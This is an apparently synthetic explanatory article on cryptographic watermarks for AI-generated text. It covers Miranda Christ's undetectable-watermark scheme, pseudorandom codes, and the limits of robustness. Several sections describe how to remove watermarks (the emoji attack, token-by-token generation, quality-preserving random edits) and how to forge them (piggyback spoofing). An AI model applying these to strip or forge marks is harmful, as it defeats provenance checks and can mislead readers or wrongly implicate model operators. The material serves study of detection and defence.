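# Miranda Christ on what cryptographic watermarks can and cannot guarantee about AI-generated text

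## What a cryptographic watermark guarantees, and why it needs randomness in the text

A watermark for AI-generated text is a hidden statistical pattern that a language model's operator places in the output during generation. Readers see ordinary prose, but a detector that holds the operator's secret key, the random string used to place the pattern, can find it. Researchers have proposed many such schemes since 2022. Some are supported only by experiments. Others come from cryptography, where the designers state exactly what a scheme guarantees and prove it from a standard assumption.

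Miranda Christ is a cryptographer who works on the proofs behind watermarks' guarantees. *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) described the first scheme that provably leaves a model's output unchanged as far as anyone without the key can tell, and almost never flags text written independently of the key. Christ finished her doctorate at Columbia University in 2026. Tal Malkin, who advised her jointly with Mihalis Yannakakis, gives the thesis title as *Cryptographic Watermarks for AI-Generated Content*. Christ spent parts of 2024 and 2025 at Google as an intern and student researcher.

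Christ, Gunn and Zamir list several reasons for watermarking AI-generated text in the slides for a talk on *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*: to catch machine-written misinformation and mass online campaigns, to identify the model behind a problematic text, to catch plagiarism, and to keep model output out of the training data of later models, which lose quality when they learn from it ("model collapse"). The last reason they list is pressure from the US government.

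### Sampling, and detection without a mark

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It uses the prompt and the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which contains 100,277 tokens for GPT-4. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again, until it draws a special token that ends the response. The probabilities are computed deterministically, so the draw is the only source of randomness. The watermarks that Christ studies change only the draw, not the model's weights. She explained on the Zero Knowledge podcast episode *How ZK inspired AI Watermarking with Miranda Christ* (2025) that they therefore require little computation.

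Without a watermark, a detector has to rely on natural differences between machine and human prose. Christ and colleagues expected those differences to disappear as models improved, and called the approach "hopeless" in the long run. In 2023, users could already evade GPTZero, a commercial detector, by telling the model to write something that evades detection or by raising the settings that make its output more random. Other researchers had trained a paraphrasing model that fooled GPTZero, the academic detector DetectGPT and OpenAI's own classifier. Researchers had also proved that such detectors need longer samples as machine text becomes more like natural text.

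The forecast has not come true so far. In a 2026 post, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who devised an early watermark while at OpenAI in 2022, writes that he still sends professors who worry about cheating to Pangram, a detector that uses no watermark (Aaronson, in *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*). According to an explanation quoted in a reader's comment under the post, Pangram works by detecting the strong preferences that developers train into today's chat models; GPT-2 and GPT-3, which only imitated the human distribution of writing, were the hardest to catch. If that is right, the argument of 2023 was sound but its premise has failed, because models became more capable without becoming more typical. That could change, and a detector of this kind still comes with no guarantee about its errors.

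The simplest watermark adds an artificial difference between AI and human text instead of relying on natural ones. The developer secretly splits the dictionary at random into a red list and a green list, and makes the model use green words more often than it otherwise would. The detector then counts green words. Christ and colleagues point out two problems with this scheme. If "banana" is on the red list, the model avoids talking about bananas, and if "bagel" is on the green list, a person who writes a lot about bagels may be falsely accused of using AI. Zhao and co-authors fixed the second problem by making the detector count distinct words. The first remains because the detector relies on the model's preference for green words.

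### Undetectability, soundness and completeness

Christ and colleagues define a watermarking scheme as three algorithms. Setup produces the secret key. Wat takes a prompt and returns a watermarked response. Detect takes a text and the key and returns true or false. Detect doesn't use the prompt or the model's probabilities, because a teacher checking an essay has neither. A security parameter λ, roughly the length of the key, determines how hard the scheme is to break. A probability is negligible if it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in λ.

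Undetectability is a statement about a game. An efficient algorithm D, the distinguisher, can query the original model and also a second machine, which is either the original again or the watermarked version. D may choose any prompts it likes, each in the light of earlier answers, and must then output a guess. The scheme is undetectable if, for every such D,

|Pr[D(Model, Model) = 1] − Pr[D(Model, Wat) = 1]| ≤ negl(λ).

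This definition also protects quality. If an efficient test gave watermarked answers lower scores, it could be used to tell them apart from unwatermarked ones, which the definition rules out. Even if an operator published the key and let everyone detect the watermark, the text would be just as good for any purpose that doesn't involve the key. The definition must be limited to efficient tests. The authors prove that an adversary with unlimited computing time could try every possible key and so detect the watermark in any sound scheme that marks a fair share of its outputs.

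Soundness means that for every text x, the probability over a random key that Detect returns true is negligible. The text is fixed before the key is drawn, so the guarantee covers a person who writes independently of the key. It does not cover someone who collects watermarked outputs and tries to imitate them. Resistance to that is a separate property called unforgeability.

Completeness needs a more careful definition, because some responses cannot be watermarked without a noticeable change. If a user asks the model to repeat a given sentence and it always does so, any alteration would be obvious. Christ and colleagues therefore measure how much chance went into the particular response. The empirical entropy of an output x is −log₂ of the probability that the model answers the prompt with x, which is the number of random bits used in producing it. The slides give an example of 13 tokens.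 The first six had probability 1, so they contribute no entropy. The other seven had probabilities between 0.1 and 0.8 and contribute just under 10 bits in total, including 3.3 from the least likely token. A scheme is b(L)-complete if an unedited output of length L with at least b(L) bits of empirical entropy escapes detection only with negligible probability. A stronger version, substring completeness, requires the same for every contiguous passage with enough entropy, so that such a passage can be detected even when quoted on its own.

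Christ, Gunn and Zamir call undetectability and soundness "completely crucial" and build the scheme so that both hold for any model and any text. They argue for undetectability on commercial grounds. The developer of a leading model is unlikely to make it worse on purpose, and because people use the model in so many ways, any noticeable change is likely to do harm somewhere. They argue for soundness on moral grounds, writing that falsely accusing people of using a language model "should be completely unacceptable". By 2023 newspapers had reported such accusations against students. The 2023 text adds that they are more common for non-native writers of English, which the conference version of *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2024) softens to "may be". When the requirements conflict, the scheme sacrifices completeness, missing a machine-written text rather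 than accusing a human.

The commercial argument probably overstates the benefit of undetectability. Aaronson reports that OpenAI's leadership declined to deploy his watermark mainly because they feared customers would dislike the idea and leave. A proof about output quality does not address that fear.

### Hiding the mark in the draw

The scheme treats a language model as a source of bits, each with its own probability of being 1. This works for any model because its tokens can be written in binary. For GPT-4, 17 bits are enough to give every token its own codeword.

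Take one bit to which the model gives probability 0.6 of being 1. Ordinary sampling amounts to drawing a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and outputting 1 if u ≤ 0.6. The watermarked generator does the same, except that u comes from the key. To a user without the key, u could lie anywhere, so a 1 appears 60% of the time, exactly as before. The key holder knows u. With u = 0.2 the output has to be 1, with u = 0.9 it has to be 0, and over many bits low numbers go with ones and high numbers with zeros. Somebody writing without the key produces no such correlation. (A green list that favoured the 1 would have pushed 0.6 up to 0.8, say, and a user could notice that by asking often enough.)

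To measure the correlation, the detector scores each bit as ln(1/u) if it is 1 and ln(1/(1 − u)) if it is 0. For unmarked text the average score is 1. For marked text it is 1 + ln 2 · H, where H is the entropy of that bit under the model. If the model gives a bit probability 0.6 of being 1, the entropy is 0.97 bits and the average score is 1.67. At probability 0.99 the average is 1.06, and at probability 1 it is 1, the same as for unmarked text. The detector can compute the scores from the text and the numbers u, without the model's probabilities.

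So far this marks a single response. If an operator stored one long list of random numbers and used the j-th number for the j-th bit of every response, each response would look perfectly natural on its own, but the same prompt would return the same text every time, and responses to different prompts would have correlated opening words. The numbers therefore have to be fresh for each response, but the detector must still be able to recover them.

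Aaronson's scheme of 2022 gets them from a pseudorandom function, a keyed function whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. He applies it to the few tokens just before the current one. The detector can read those tokens off the page, so it can recompute the numbers. The weakness is repetition: whenever the same short phrase comes round again, so does the same number. As Christ and colleagues put it, his guarantee holds only while no two outputs share a run of that length, and a user can easily write prompts that force one. Aaronson concedes the point in his post, where he writes that Christ, Gunn and Zamir "substantially improved my scheme". (The descendants of his version are nonetheless what companies now use, including Anthropic, Google and, in Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, Mistral.)

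In their improved scheme, the generator first samples normally, with true randomness and no mark. It adds up the empirical entropy of the bits it produces, which it can calculate because it has the model's probabilities at every step. Once the total reaches λ, it uses everything written so far as a seed, r. For each later bit, at position i, it computes F(r, i), where F is the pseudorandom function under the secret key, and outputs 1 if F(r, i) is at most the model's probability of a 1, and 0 otherwise.

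Undetectability now depends on seeds not repeating, because a fresh seed gives numbers that look freshly random. A seed has at least λ bits of entropy, so the chance that a new response's seed matches a particular earlier one is at most 2^−λ, and the chance that the t-th response repeats any earlier seed is at most (t − 1) · 2^−λ. The slides show a sample essay on music and mathematics with a 40-bit seed. That is fine for a demonstration, but over a million responses the bound on a repeat adds up to nearly one half. With 128-bit seeds, the bound over the same number of responses is about 10^−27.

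The detector does not know where the seed ends, so it tries every possible prefix of the text. Suppose that a prefix r ends at bit i of a text of L bits. Write v_j for F(r, j) where the text has a 1, and for 1 − F(r, j) where it has a 0. The detector flags the text if, for some i, the sum of ln(1/v_j) over the remaining bits satisfies

Σ ln(1/v_j) > (L − i) + λ · √(L − i).

The first term on the right is the average total for unmarked text, and √(L − i) is the standard deviation of that total, so the threshold is λ standard deviations above the average. Christ and colleagues show that unmarked text passes the threshold with probability at most (4/5)^λ for any one prefix, and so at most L · (4/5)^λ overall. For λ = 128 and a text of 10,000 bits, this bound is about four in a billion. It holds for any author and any style, provided the text doesn't depend on the key.

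A variant of the scheme makes the watermark detectable in extracts. The generator marks each block of text until the block has gathered enough entropy, then uses it as the seed for the next block, continuing to the end of the text. A detector can then find the watermark in any passage that contains two consecutive blocks intact.

### Why predictable text goes unmarked

For the basic scheme, detection provably succeeds once the output has (4/ln 2) · λ · √L bits of empirical entropy, or about 5.8 · λ · √L. For a given marked text, the total score is distributed like that of unmarked text plus ln 2 times the empirical entropy of the part after the seed. The detector's threshold is λ · √L above the average score for unmarked text, and chance can lower the score by another λ · √L. The added amount must therefore reach 2 · λ · √L, which takes (2/ln 2) · λ · √L bits of entropy after the seed. Doubling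 that figure allows for the entropy the seed uses.

The signal thus grows with entropy, while the noise grows with the square root of length. Quantitative linguists have found that entropy per unit of text stays roughly constant through a document, and Christ and colleagues report measuring the same pattern in popular language models, so "enough entropy" informally means "long enough". More predictable text has to be longer. If each bit carries h bits of entropy, the condition h · L ≥ 5.8 · λ · √L becomes L ≥ (5.8 · λ/h)², so halving the entropy per bit quadruples the required length.

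These constants come from the proof and are not practical lengths. Taken literally, λ = 128 with the maximum entropy in every bit would require about 546,000 bits, or 32,000 GPT-4 tokens, for sufficiently certain detection. No working detector would set its threshold 128 standard deviations above the average, since five or six already makes false alarms very rare for long texts. The fourfold rule still applies in practice, and text with too little entropy still passes as unmarked.

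The same authors sketch a scheme that avoids the √L, with an entropy requirement of 6λ bits whatever the response's length. It generates whole responses over and over until the keyed function maps one of them to a string of b zeros, and the detector checks for the zeros. A human text passes with probability 2^−b, and each marked response takes about 2^b runs of the model, so a false-alarm rate of one in a million means about a million generations per answer. At any practical b, the false-alarm rate is too high for soundness in the strict sense. Whether one scheme can have both strict soundness and an entropy requirement that doesn't grow with length is an open problem.

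To stay undetectable, any watermark needs a minimum amount of entropy in the text. Theorem 10 of the 2023 paper states that if a sound scheme marks a non-negligible share of outputs with at most t bits of empirical entropy, then a distinguisher can detect the watermark with a number of queries that grows exponentially in t (times a polynomial in λ). The proof is mostly a counting argument. An output with at most t bits of entropy has probability at least 2^−t, so there are at most 2^t such outputs, and each appears often enough for a user to estimate its frequency by repeating the prompt. An answer with 10 bits of entropy appears on average once in 1,024 tries. If the watermark makes it more or less common, several thousand repetitions may be enough to show the change. When t is large, this test takes too many queries to be practical, so the watermark can go undetected.

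A model that is random on average may still be impossible to watermark reliably. Christ and colleagues construct one that nearly always returns an empty answer and occasionally returns a very long random string. Its average entropy can be made arbitrarily high, but any sound and undetectable scheme will leave almost all its answers unmarked. They therefore measure entropy separately for each output.

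Ordinary requests also differ in this way, though less starkly. Christ and colleagues plot the entropy of each token in a GPT-3.5 model's answers to two prompts, one asking for an essay and the other for a proof that the independent set problem reduces to 3SAT, a standard computer science exercise. An essay can continue in many ways after each sentence, but a proof has to define the same objects and draw the same inferences whoever writes it, so much of its wording is predictable from what came before. Aaronson discusses an extreme case with a commenter, the token after "2+2=", which leaves almost no room for a watermark. He is less worried about computer code. Variable names, spacing and the choice between a+b and b+a all leave room, he argues, and a program contains many such choices. That is a plausible guess about typical code, but he offers no measurements, and a ten-line function contains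 few such choices.

In *Can We Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?*, a paper from the 2026 Symposium on Foundations of Responsible Computing, Mazor, Morgan and Pass study how little entropy per token a watermark needs if it must also survive some editing. Earlier schemes of this kind needed many tokens with entropy on the order of the logarithm of the vocabulary size, unless one made strong assumptions about the model's output. The new scheme works for any vocabulary size and needs only a constant fraction of tokens with one bit of entropy each, meaning that the model gave the token it chose a probability of one half or less.

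The watermark uses a secret function that assigns every token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1. At each step, the generator draws two candidate tokens from the model's distribution. If their labels differ, it keeps the one whose label matches the next bit of a hidden codeword. If their labels are the same, it picks either at random. The codeword looks random without the key, so the choice looks like a coin toss and the output distribution appears unchanged. When the model is evenly split between two words with different labels, the kept token matches the codeword three times in four, and error correction handles the mismatches. Under a hardness assumption about noisy linear equations, similar to standard ones, the watermark survives random replacement of just under half the tokens.

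Mazor and colleagues also point out that the 2023 scheme already works on text this predictable, and on even more predictable text, as long as a large enough block reaches the detector unchanged. Text with one bit of entropy per token can therefore be watermarked, but the unchanged block has to be longer, and random edits to even a small fixed fraction of the words will leave no such block.

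## Whether a watermark can survive editing and paraphrase

The 2023 scheme works only if at least one long enough passage reaches the detector unchanged, and Christ and colleagues acknowledge that a user can easily prevent this. In the "emoji attack" they describe, a user asks the model to put an emoji between every two words and then deletes the emojis, which leaves none of the runs of consecutive tokens that the detector looks for. The attack also defeats Aaronson's scheme. A user can also ask for the answer in another language and translate it, replace words with synonyms, or paraphrase the whole text. These changes may make the prose worse, and the risk grows with the number of words changed, but a loss of quality isn't guaranteed.

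Someone who can write the text without the model has no watermark to remove. Christ, Golowich and colleagues (2025) accept this as a limit on every possible scheme in *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles*. A proof can still show that a scheme is robust, meaning that its watermark remains detectable after a stated kind and amount of editing.

### Removing a watermark one token at a time

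The full version of the 2023 paper contains a proof that any undetectable watermark can be removed if users can choose how a response begins. A model is "prefix-specifiable" if a user can supply the opening words of an answer and have the model continue exactly as if it had written them. With such a model, a user can request an answer one token at a time, supplying the tokens so far with each query, which takes as many queries as there are tokens in the text.

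The resulting text carries no watermark because the scheme is undetectable. If the watermarked model's next-token probabilities differed noticeably from the original model's at any step, a user could detect the watermark by repeating that query. Undetectability rules this out, so the finished text has almost exactly the same distribution as unmarked text, and by soundness the detector almost never flags it.

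This is another case of the low-entropy limit, since a single token rarely contains more than a few bits of entropy. In the 2023 scheme, the opening of each response is unmarked and serves as the seed, so a user who keeps only the first token of each response collects only unmarked text.

How practical this method is depends on the interface and the price. In 2023 ChatGPT did not let users write the start of a response. OpenAI's Playground did, although Christ and colleagues were not certain that the model treated the supplied words exactly like its own. Users of any chatbot can also ask for a particular opening. An 8,000-token text from GPT-4 normally cost $0.48, but generating it token by token would have cost $960.36, almost all of it for rereading the growing text at every step. Christ and colleagues judged the method probably impractical for reasonable lengths. It is more practical for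 short texts because the cost grows with the square of the length. By the same arithmetic, an 800-token essay would have cost less than $10.

### Codewords in place of random bits

The 2023 paper left open whether an undetectable watermark could survive edits that leave only scattered pieces of the original text. Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, showed that it can, using a new cryptographic tool called a pseudorandom code. An ordinary error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that a receiver can recover it after some symbols have changed. That redundancy is normally easy to see. In a pseudorandom code, the encoded strings look random to anyone without the key, but the key holder can recognise them even after errors. It was not obvious that such codes could exist, because error correction requires structure, and that structure has to be invisible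 without the key.

To watermark a response, the generator draws a fresh codeword and uses its bits in place of the random bits that would normally drive the sampling. Let p be the model's probability that the next bit of text is 1, and x the next bit of the codeword. The generator outputs 1 with these probabilities:

- if p ≤ ½: 2p when x = 1, and 0 when x = 0;
- if p > ½: 1 when x = 1, and 2p − 1 when x = 0.

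When x is a fair coin flip, both rules give a 1 with overall probability p, the same as in the model's own distribution. Each bit of text matches its codeword bit with probability ½ plus the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is 90% for p = 0.6 but only 51% for p = 0.99. The text is therefore a noisy copy of the codeword, and the noise increases as the text becomes more predictable. The detector runs the decoder directly on the bits of the text.

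The watermark preserves quality because the codewords look random. If the bits were truly random, the output would have exactly the model's distribution. A user who could distinguish watermarked output could therefore also tell codewords from random strings, which the code's definition rules out. Robustness comes from error correction. The decoder already has to handle mismatches from sampling, and editing adds more. If sampling flips 10% of the bits and editing independently flips another 10%, then 18% end up wrong.

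Christ and Gunn's codes hide a set of parity checks, each a short secret list of positions that must contain an even number of ones. A toy example uses 12-bit strings and six checks: (1, 4, 9), (2, 7, 12), (3, 5, 10), (6, 8, 11), (1, 7, 10) and (2, 5, 8). The string 0111 1000 1001 passes all six, but looks unremarkable to anyone who doesn't know the lists. If an editor flips bits 4 and 11, the string becomes 0110 1000 1011, which fails (1, 4, 9) and (6, 8, 11) but passes the other four. An unrelated string passes three on average, so passing four is weak evidence of a watermark. With 1,000 such checks and the same share of flipped bits, about 648 would pass, compared with about 500 for unrelated text, with a standard deviation of 16.

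If each bit flips with probability δ, a check on t positions passes with probability ½ + ½(1 − 2δ)^t, so the margin over chance shrinks exponentially as t grows. With one bit in six flipped, fewer than 300 three-position checks put the expected number of passes five standard deviations above chance, but ten-position checks require more than 80,000. Short checks are easier for an outsider to find by trying every combination of positions. Christ and Gunn compromise by making the length of a check grow with the logarithm of the codeword's length.

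The claim that codewords look random rests on an assumption called learning parity with noise. The encoder takes a random combination of the columns of a matrix, adding them bit by bit so that two ones cancel, and then flips a fixed share of the resulting bits. The assumption is that no efficient algorithm can tell the results from random strings, even if it is given the matrix. Cryptographers have long relied on this assumption, but Christ and Gunn need either a stronger version, which holds even against algorithms that run for about 2^√n steps, or the usual version together with a less standard assumption called planted XOR. A reviewer pointed out that planted XOR was false for the parameters in an early draft, and Christ and Gunn changed them.

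### Which edits the codes withstand

Christ and Gunn's watermark survives random substitutions in any fixed fraction of the bits below one half, provided the text has enough entropy. It also survives cropping. Deletions are harder to handle because a single missing bit shifts all the later ones. The encoder therefore represents each bit of the codeword by whether a whole block of text bits contains more ones or more zeros. Random deletions move the block boundaries only a little and usually leave the majority unchanged. With this encoding, the scheme can tolerate any fixed rate of random deletions below 100%. It was the first undetectable watermark to withstand an emoji attack in which the emojis appear at random places.

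The proof for deletions assumes that the text repeats few words and that sampling introduces errors independently in each bit. Golowich and Moitra (2025), in *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes*, object that this contradicts decades of linguistics, since earlier words strongly influence later ones. The proof also assumes that words are deleted at random, which is not how real editors work. Golowich and Moitra's scheme tolerates insertions, deletions and substitutions chosen by an adversary, up to a constant fraction of the text. It treats each token as the label of a position in the hidden codeword. A token then carries the same information wherever it appears, so adding or removing a word does not misalign the rest.

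That method needs a large vocabulary and a lot of entropy. Each token must carry, on average, a constant fraction of the maximum possible entropy, which is 16.6 bits for GPT-4's vocabulary. Ordinary text has about one bit per word. Golowich and Moitra suggest grouping tokens into larger units, but do not prove that this solves the problem.

An attacker may also study the watermark before choosing the edits. *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (Alrabiah, Ananth, Christ and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the danger with an example from Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach, in which a model leaves its answer unmarked whenever the prompt contains a watermark. Under the older definitions, this model is as robust as the scheme it was built from, yet a user can remove the watermark by feeding one answer back in as a prompt. Alrabiah and colleagues prove that a slightly modified version of the 2024 code does not have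 this weakness. It withstands any fraction of substitutions below one half, even when the attacker has seen many codewords and used them to choose the errors.

They then build an "ideal" code, which stays secure even when the attacker can query both the generator and the detector. This code also carries a message, which lowers the limit to one quarter. Codewords for two different messages typically differ in about half their positions, so a string midway between them differs from each in only about a quarter, and no decoder could tell which message it came from. These results cover only substitutions.

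In the December 2025 paper, Christ and colleagues combine most of these properties in a code over single bits. It tolerates a constant rate of insertions, deletions and substitutions, even if the attacker knows the detection key and has unlimited computing power. An operator could therefore publish the key without making the watermark easier to remove by edits within that rate. To build the code, they start from a Reed–Solomon code, a standard error-correcting code based on polynomials, then secretly shuffle the positions, relabel the symbols at each position and add random errors.

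This also avoids a weakness of the earlier codes, whose short hidden patterns an attacker could find in roughly n^(log n) steps for codewords of length n. In one practical image watermark, the most robust setting used checks of only three positions, so an attacker could recover the key in about n³ steps.

The guarantee relies on a new assumption, that the scrambled codewords look random. This provably follows from an earlier conjecture about "permuted puzzles", which other cryptographers had used for private database lookups. The assumption would also provably be false in general without the shuffling, the relabelling or the noise. These findings are useful evidence, but the conjecture has had much less scrutiny than learning parity with noise. The watermark is also guaranteed to survive only a small rate of edits. For text with α bits of entropy per token, that rate shrinks roughly as α⁷,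 so halving the entropy cuts it by a factor of about 128. The result establishes that such a watermark can exist, but does not provide a useful edit rate for ordinary prose.

### Why no watermark withstands unlimited editing

All these guarantees hold only if the text changes by a limited amount. In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) consider attacks without that limit. They call a watermark strong if no efficient attacker can remove it without clearly lowering the quality of the output, and weak if it resists only a specified set of changes. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible if the attacker can judge how good an answer is, the attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of keeping the quality, and a long chain of such changes mixes well. Mixing well means that the chain can reach any good answer from any other, and that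 the result eventually stops depending on the starting answer.

The attacker makes a change, keeps it if the answer is no worse, and repeats. Neither the changes nor the judgements depend on the secret key. After enough repetitions, the answer no longer depends on the original text, so it is independent of the key too, and the detector flags it only at its false-positive rate. Removal is possible partly because of soundness, which Christ and co-authors insist on, since a detector that rarely flags innocent authors' work must leave nearly all good answers unflagged. In the simplest version of the theorem, the attacker succeeds almost half the time, and under slightly stronger conditions, almost always.

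The attacker does not have to preserve the meaning of the original. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist and co-author of the paper, gives an example in his talk on the result, *The Impossibility of (Strong) Watermarking* (2023). A student who wants an A doesn't care which essay ChatGPT wrote, as long as it is good. Barak argues that a model able to write a good essay should also be able to grade one. That is plausible for school essays, and more so now than with the models of 2023. It is less certain where quality depends on facts that the grading model cannot check. Barak and his co-authors assume "without formal proof" that verification is easier than generation.

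An operator cannot easily block this attack by watermarking the judge's output. Edelman, Zhang and Barak (2023) point out in *Watermarking in the Sand*, a blog post about the paper, that a grade is a single number or a yes-or-no answer, which has too little entropy to carry a watermark.

An attacker may be unable to make small changes when a prompt has only one good answer, such as the solution to a set of equations in a prescribed format. But no watermark can exist there either, so this exception does little for the defender. Mixing is the most doubtful premise, because a large set of good answers need not be connected by small steps. In a proof or a computer program, changing one definition can break everything that relies on it until the other parts are changed too, and every version in between would fail the quality test. Even when the chain does mix, the attacker's work depends on the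 mixing time, which the theorem does not bound in general. The mixing premise looks much safer for an essay, where sentences can change more or less independently.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on three text watermarks in Llama 2, an open model from Meta, using passages of about 200 tokens. Before the attack, the average detection scores were 3.5 to 8.2 standard deviations above chance. The attack lowered all three averages below 1.645, the usual threshold for a 5% false-positive rate. Longer passages made the original watermark easier to detect but did not stop the attack from removing it.

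GPT-4, used as an independent judge, gave the attacked texts average scores between −0.07 and −0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1. These scores probably understate the damage, since they count only strong preferences and cover only texts that lost their watermark in the attack. One sample essay begins its argument with "This popularly believed scholarly statement sparks a heated scholarly debate", awkward wording that a teacher might well mark down. None of the three watermarks uses a pseudorandom code, so the tests do not measure how much more editing an attacker would need to do to remove one that does.

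The impossibility theorem nevertheless applies to pseudorandom codes, without contradicting the proofs of robustness. Flipping half the bits at random erases every trace of a codeword, so Alrabiah and colleagues note that no code can guarantee detection at that point. A long enough chain of changes has the same effect. Zhang and colleagues say that a watermark may resist attackers who can make only limited changes, but they do not address that case. In their 2025 paper, Christ and colleagues cite the impossibility result as their reason for considering only restricted attackers, such as those who make a bounded number of edits.

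The remaining disagreement is over how useful weak watermarks are. Barak says that they "can still be useful for several applications", and the paper mentions keeping AI text out of training data and making cheating or misinformation harder. Edelman and colleagues add that most adversarial settings need a strong watermark, and that regulation should rest on a realistic view of what watermarks can do. Golowich and Moitra have a more modest goal, which is to handle "honest" editors who are only improving a text and "lazy" ones such as a student with a deadline. It is reasonable to assume that these users will make a limited number of edits, at least if they edit by hand. But a lazy student can also paste the essay into a paraphrasing tool, which may change most of the words in seconds.

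### Marking the meaning instead of the words

A full paraphrase can exceed any of the proven edit limits, and a translation replaces practically every token. A watermark that survived either would have to be in the content rather than the wording. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, the write-up of a talk from October 2025, Aaronson poses the open problem of whether one can watermark text at "the level of the underlying ideas", and how to define success. He names Christ, Gunn, Zamir and Barak among those who have made progress on it.

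Alrabiah and colleagues point out that a watermark can embed a pseudorandom codeword in a semantic representation of the content instead of its surface. Gunn, Zhao and Song have done this for images. Their generator builds each picture from a fixed-length list of numbers, which contains the watermark. The detector first estimates this list from the picture. Because the list's length never changes, any edit to the picture appears as substitutions in the list, the kind of error that pseudorandom codes handle best.

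A text watermark would need a similar list, computed from an essay's content, that barely changes under paraphrase and translation and that the generator can steer without anyone noticing. Low entropy is likely to be an obstacle here too. A request to summarise a report fixes most of the ideas, so most of the freedom is in the wording, which a paraphrase replaces. An open-ended essay allows more choice of arguments and examples, but still far fewer choices than it has words. The impossibility theorem would also still apply to a watermark in the ideas, because the attacker in that theorem is free to end up with a different essay.

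## Forged marks, tracing misuse, and models anyone can download

A watermark that survives editing can end up on statements the model never made. This is a serious problem for identifying the model behind a harmful text, one of the uses Christ and colleagues had in mind, because a false match could lead people to blame the wrong party.

### What soundness leaves out

Soundness covers only text written independently of the key, so it does not protect against someone who uses marked outputs to forge a watermark. In *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026) point out that the usual definitions allow an attacker who wants to remove a watermark to collect marked responses and query the detector, but allow an attacker who wants to cause a false alarm to do neither. This difference was reasonable when the aim was to tell machine text from honest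 human writing, or to keep a model's output out of its own training data, where wrongly discarding a few texts does little harm. But these definitions do not protect a company when someone puts its watermark on a harmful text.

Honest writers can lose the protection too. Song and Shahabi (2025), in *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models*, call the usual definition too narrow because hardly anyone can now avoid contact with marked models. If someone reads a marked answer and rewrites it thoroughly, their text is no longer independent of the key. In their 2023 slides, Christ and colleagues also ask where AI-generated text begins, using the examples of a user who asks a model to make an email more formal or correct its grammar. Correcting grammar leaves the model few choices, so the result may go unmarked. Making the email more formal leaves more choices, so a detector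 could flag it even if every claim came from its human author.

Deliberate forgery can be very easy. Suppose a model writes a 200-word paragraph about a drug, including the sentence "The drug lowers the risk of a stroke." The operator uses a green list that covers half the vocabulary, and 140 of the words are green. Unmarked text would contain about 100 green words, with a standard deviation of 7.1, so the paragraph scores 5.7 standard deviations above chance. Someone changes "lowers" to "raises" and publishes it. Even if "lowers" is green and "raises" is not, the score only falls to 5.5, and the detector still attributes the paragraph to the model, including the false medical claim.

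The cryptographic schemes have the same weakness. In the basic 2023 scheme, replacing one token after the seed changes only the scores of that token's 17 bits. With a pseudorandom code, those 17 bits are half a percent of the bits in a 200-token text, so they add little to the errors that sampling already introduces.

Pang and co-authors named this attack piggyback spoofing. *Defending LLM Watermarking Against Spoofing Attacks with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) gives an example in which an attacker turned a watermarked text full of praise into a harsh critique, and the detection score fell only from 0.95 to 0.85.

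*Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (2024) notes that the attacker still needs the model to write most of the text. A more flexible attacker learns the watermark from many outputs and can then put it on any text. In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023), Gu, Li and colleagues trained a second model on outputs from Meta's Llama 2-Chat that carried a green-list watermark. Only about one in 500 unmarked texts would by chance score as high on the watermark test as the second model's median harmful answer. An undetectable watermark should be harder to learn than a green-list one, since its outputs show no pattern to anyone without the key, but undetectability does not prevent piggyback spoofing.

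A stricter detector would not solve the problem. Under the ordinary definition of a digital signature, any text the signer did not sign is a forgery, even if it differs from a signed text by one comma. A robust watermark must remain detectable after such a small change, so Lin and colleagues conclude that the strict definition conflicts with robustness. The proofs also measure editing by the number of changed symbols, so replacing "lowers" with "raises" is no larger an edit than replacing it with "reduces". A detector that tolerates the synonym will therefore also tolerate the reversal in meaning.

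### Signatures anyone can check

The 2023 slides list "Provably unforgeable watermarks?" among future directions. Several groups have since answered the question, each with a different definition of forgery.

*Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2025) embeds a digital signature in the text. The operator makes signatures with a secret key, and anyone can check them with a public one. The generator writes a passage of ℓ tokens normally, computes a hash of it (a short fingerprint), signs the hash, and adds redundancy so that the signature can survive some errors. It then masks the result with a second hash, which makes it look like random bits. To embed each bit, the generator rewrites the next ℓ tokens until their hash equals that bit, which takes two tries on average. This can fail when the text is predictable. After "Tyrannosaurus", for example,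 the next word may be almost certain to be "Rex", whatever its hash. The redundancy allows a limited number of such bits to be wrong.

Public checking avoids two practical problems with secret-key detectors. A patient who wonders whether a medical summary is machine-written has to show it to whoever runs the detector, and a company accused in court of generating a text would run the test itself. Publishing the key of an ordinary watermark would fix both problems but would also let anyone add the watermark to any text.

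Fairoze and colleagues prove that any flagged text must share a run of at least ℓ consecutive tokens with a genuine output. Changing "lowers" to "raises" in the signed passage therefore invalidates its signature. But the guarantee covers only the copied run. The detector flags any text that contains a valid signature, so a forger could get their own document flagged by pasting an intact signed passage into it.

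The main sacrifice is robustness. One signature takes up ℓ + ℓ · λ_c tokens, where λ_c is its length in bits after the redundancy is added. Detection is guaranteed only if twice that many consecutive tokens survive unchanged. For example, if ℓ = 10 and λ_c = 300, a signature takes 3,010 tokens and the guarantee needs 6,020. Packing several bits into each block shortens the text needed for a signature but requires more tries per block. The proof that the watermark is invisible without the public key assumes that every block has enough entropy. Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach (2024) remark in *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* that a user could probably write prompts that violate this assumption.

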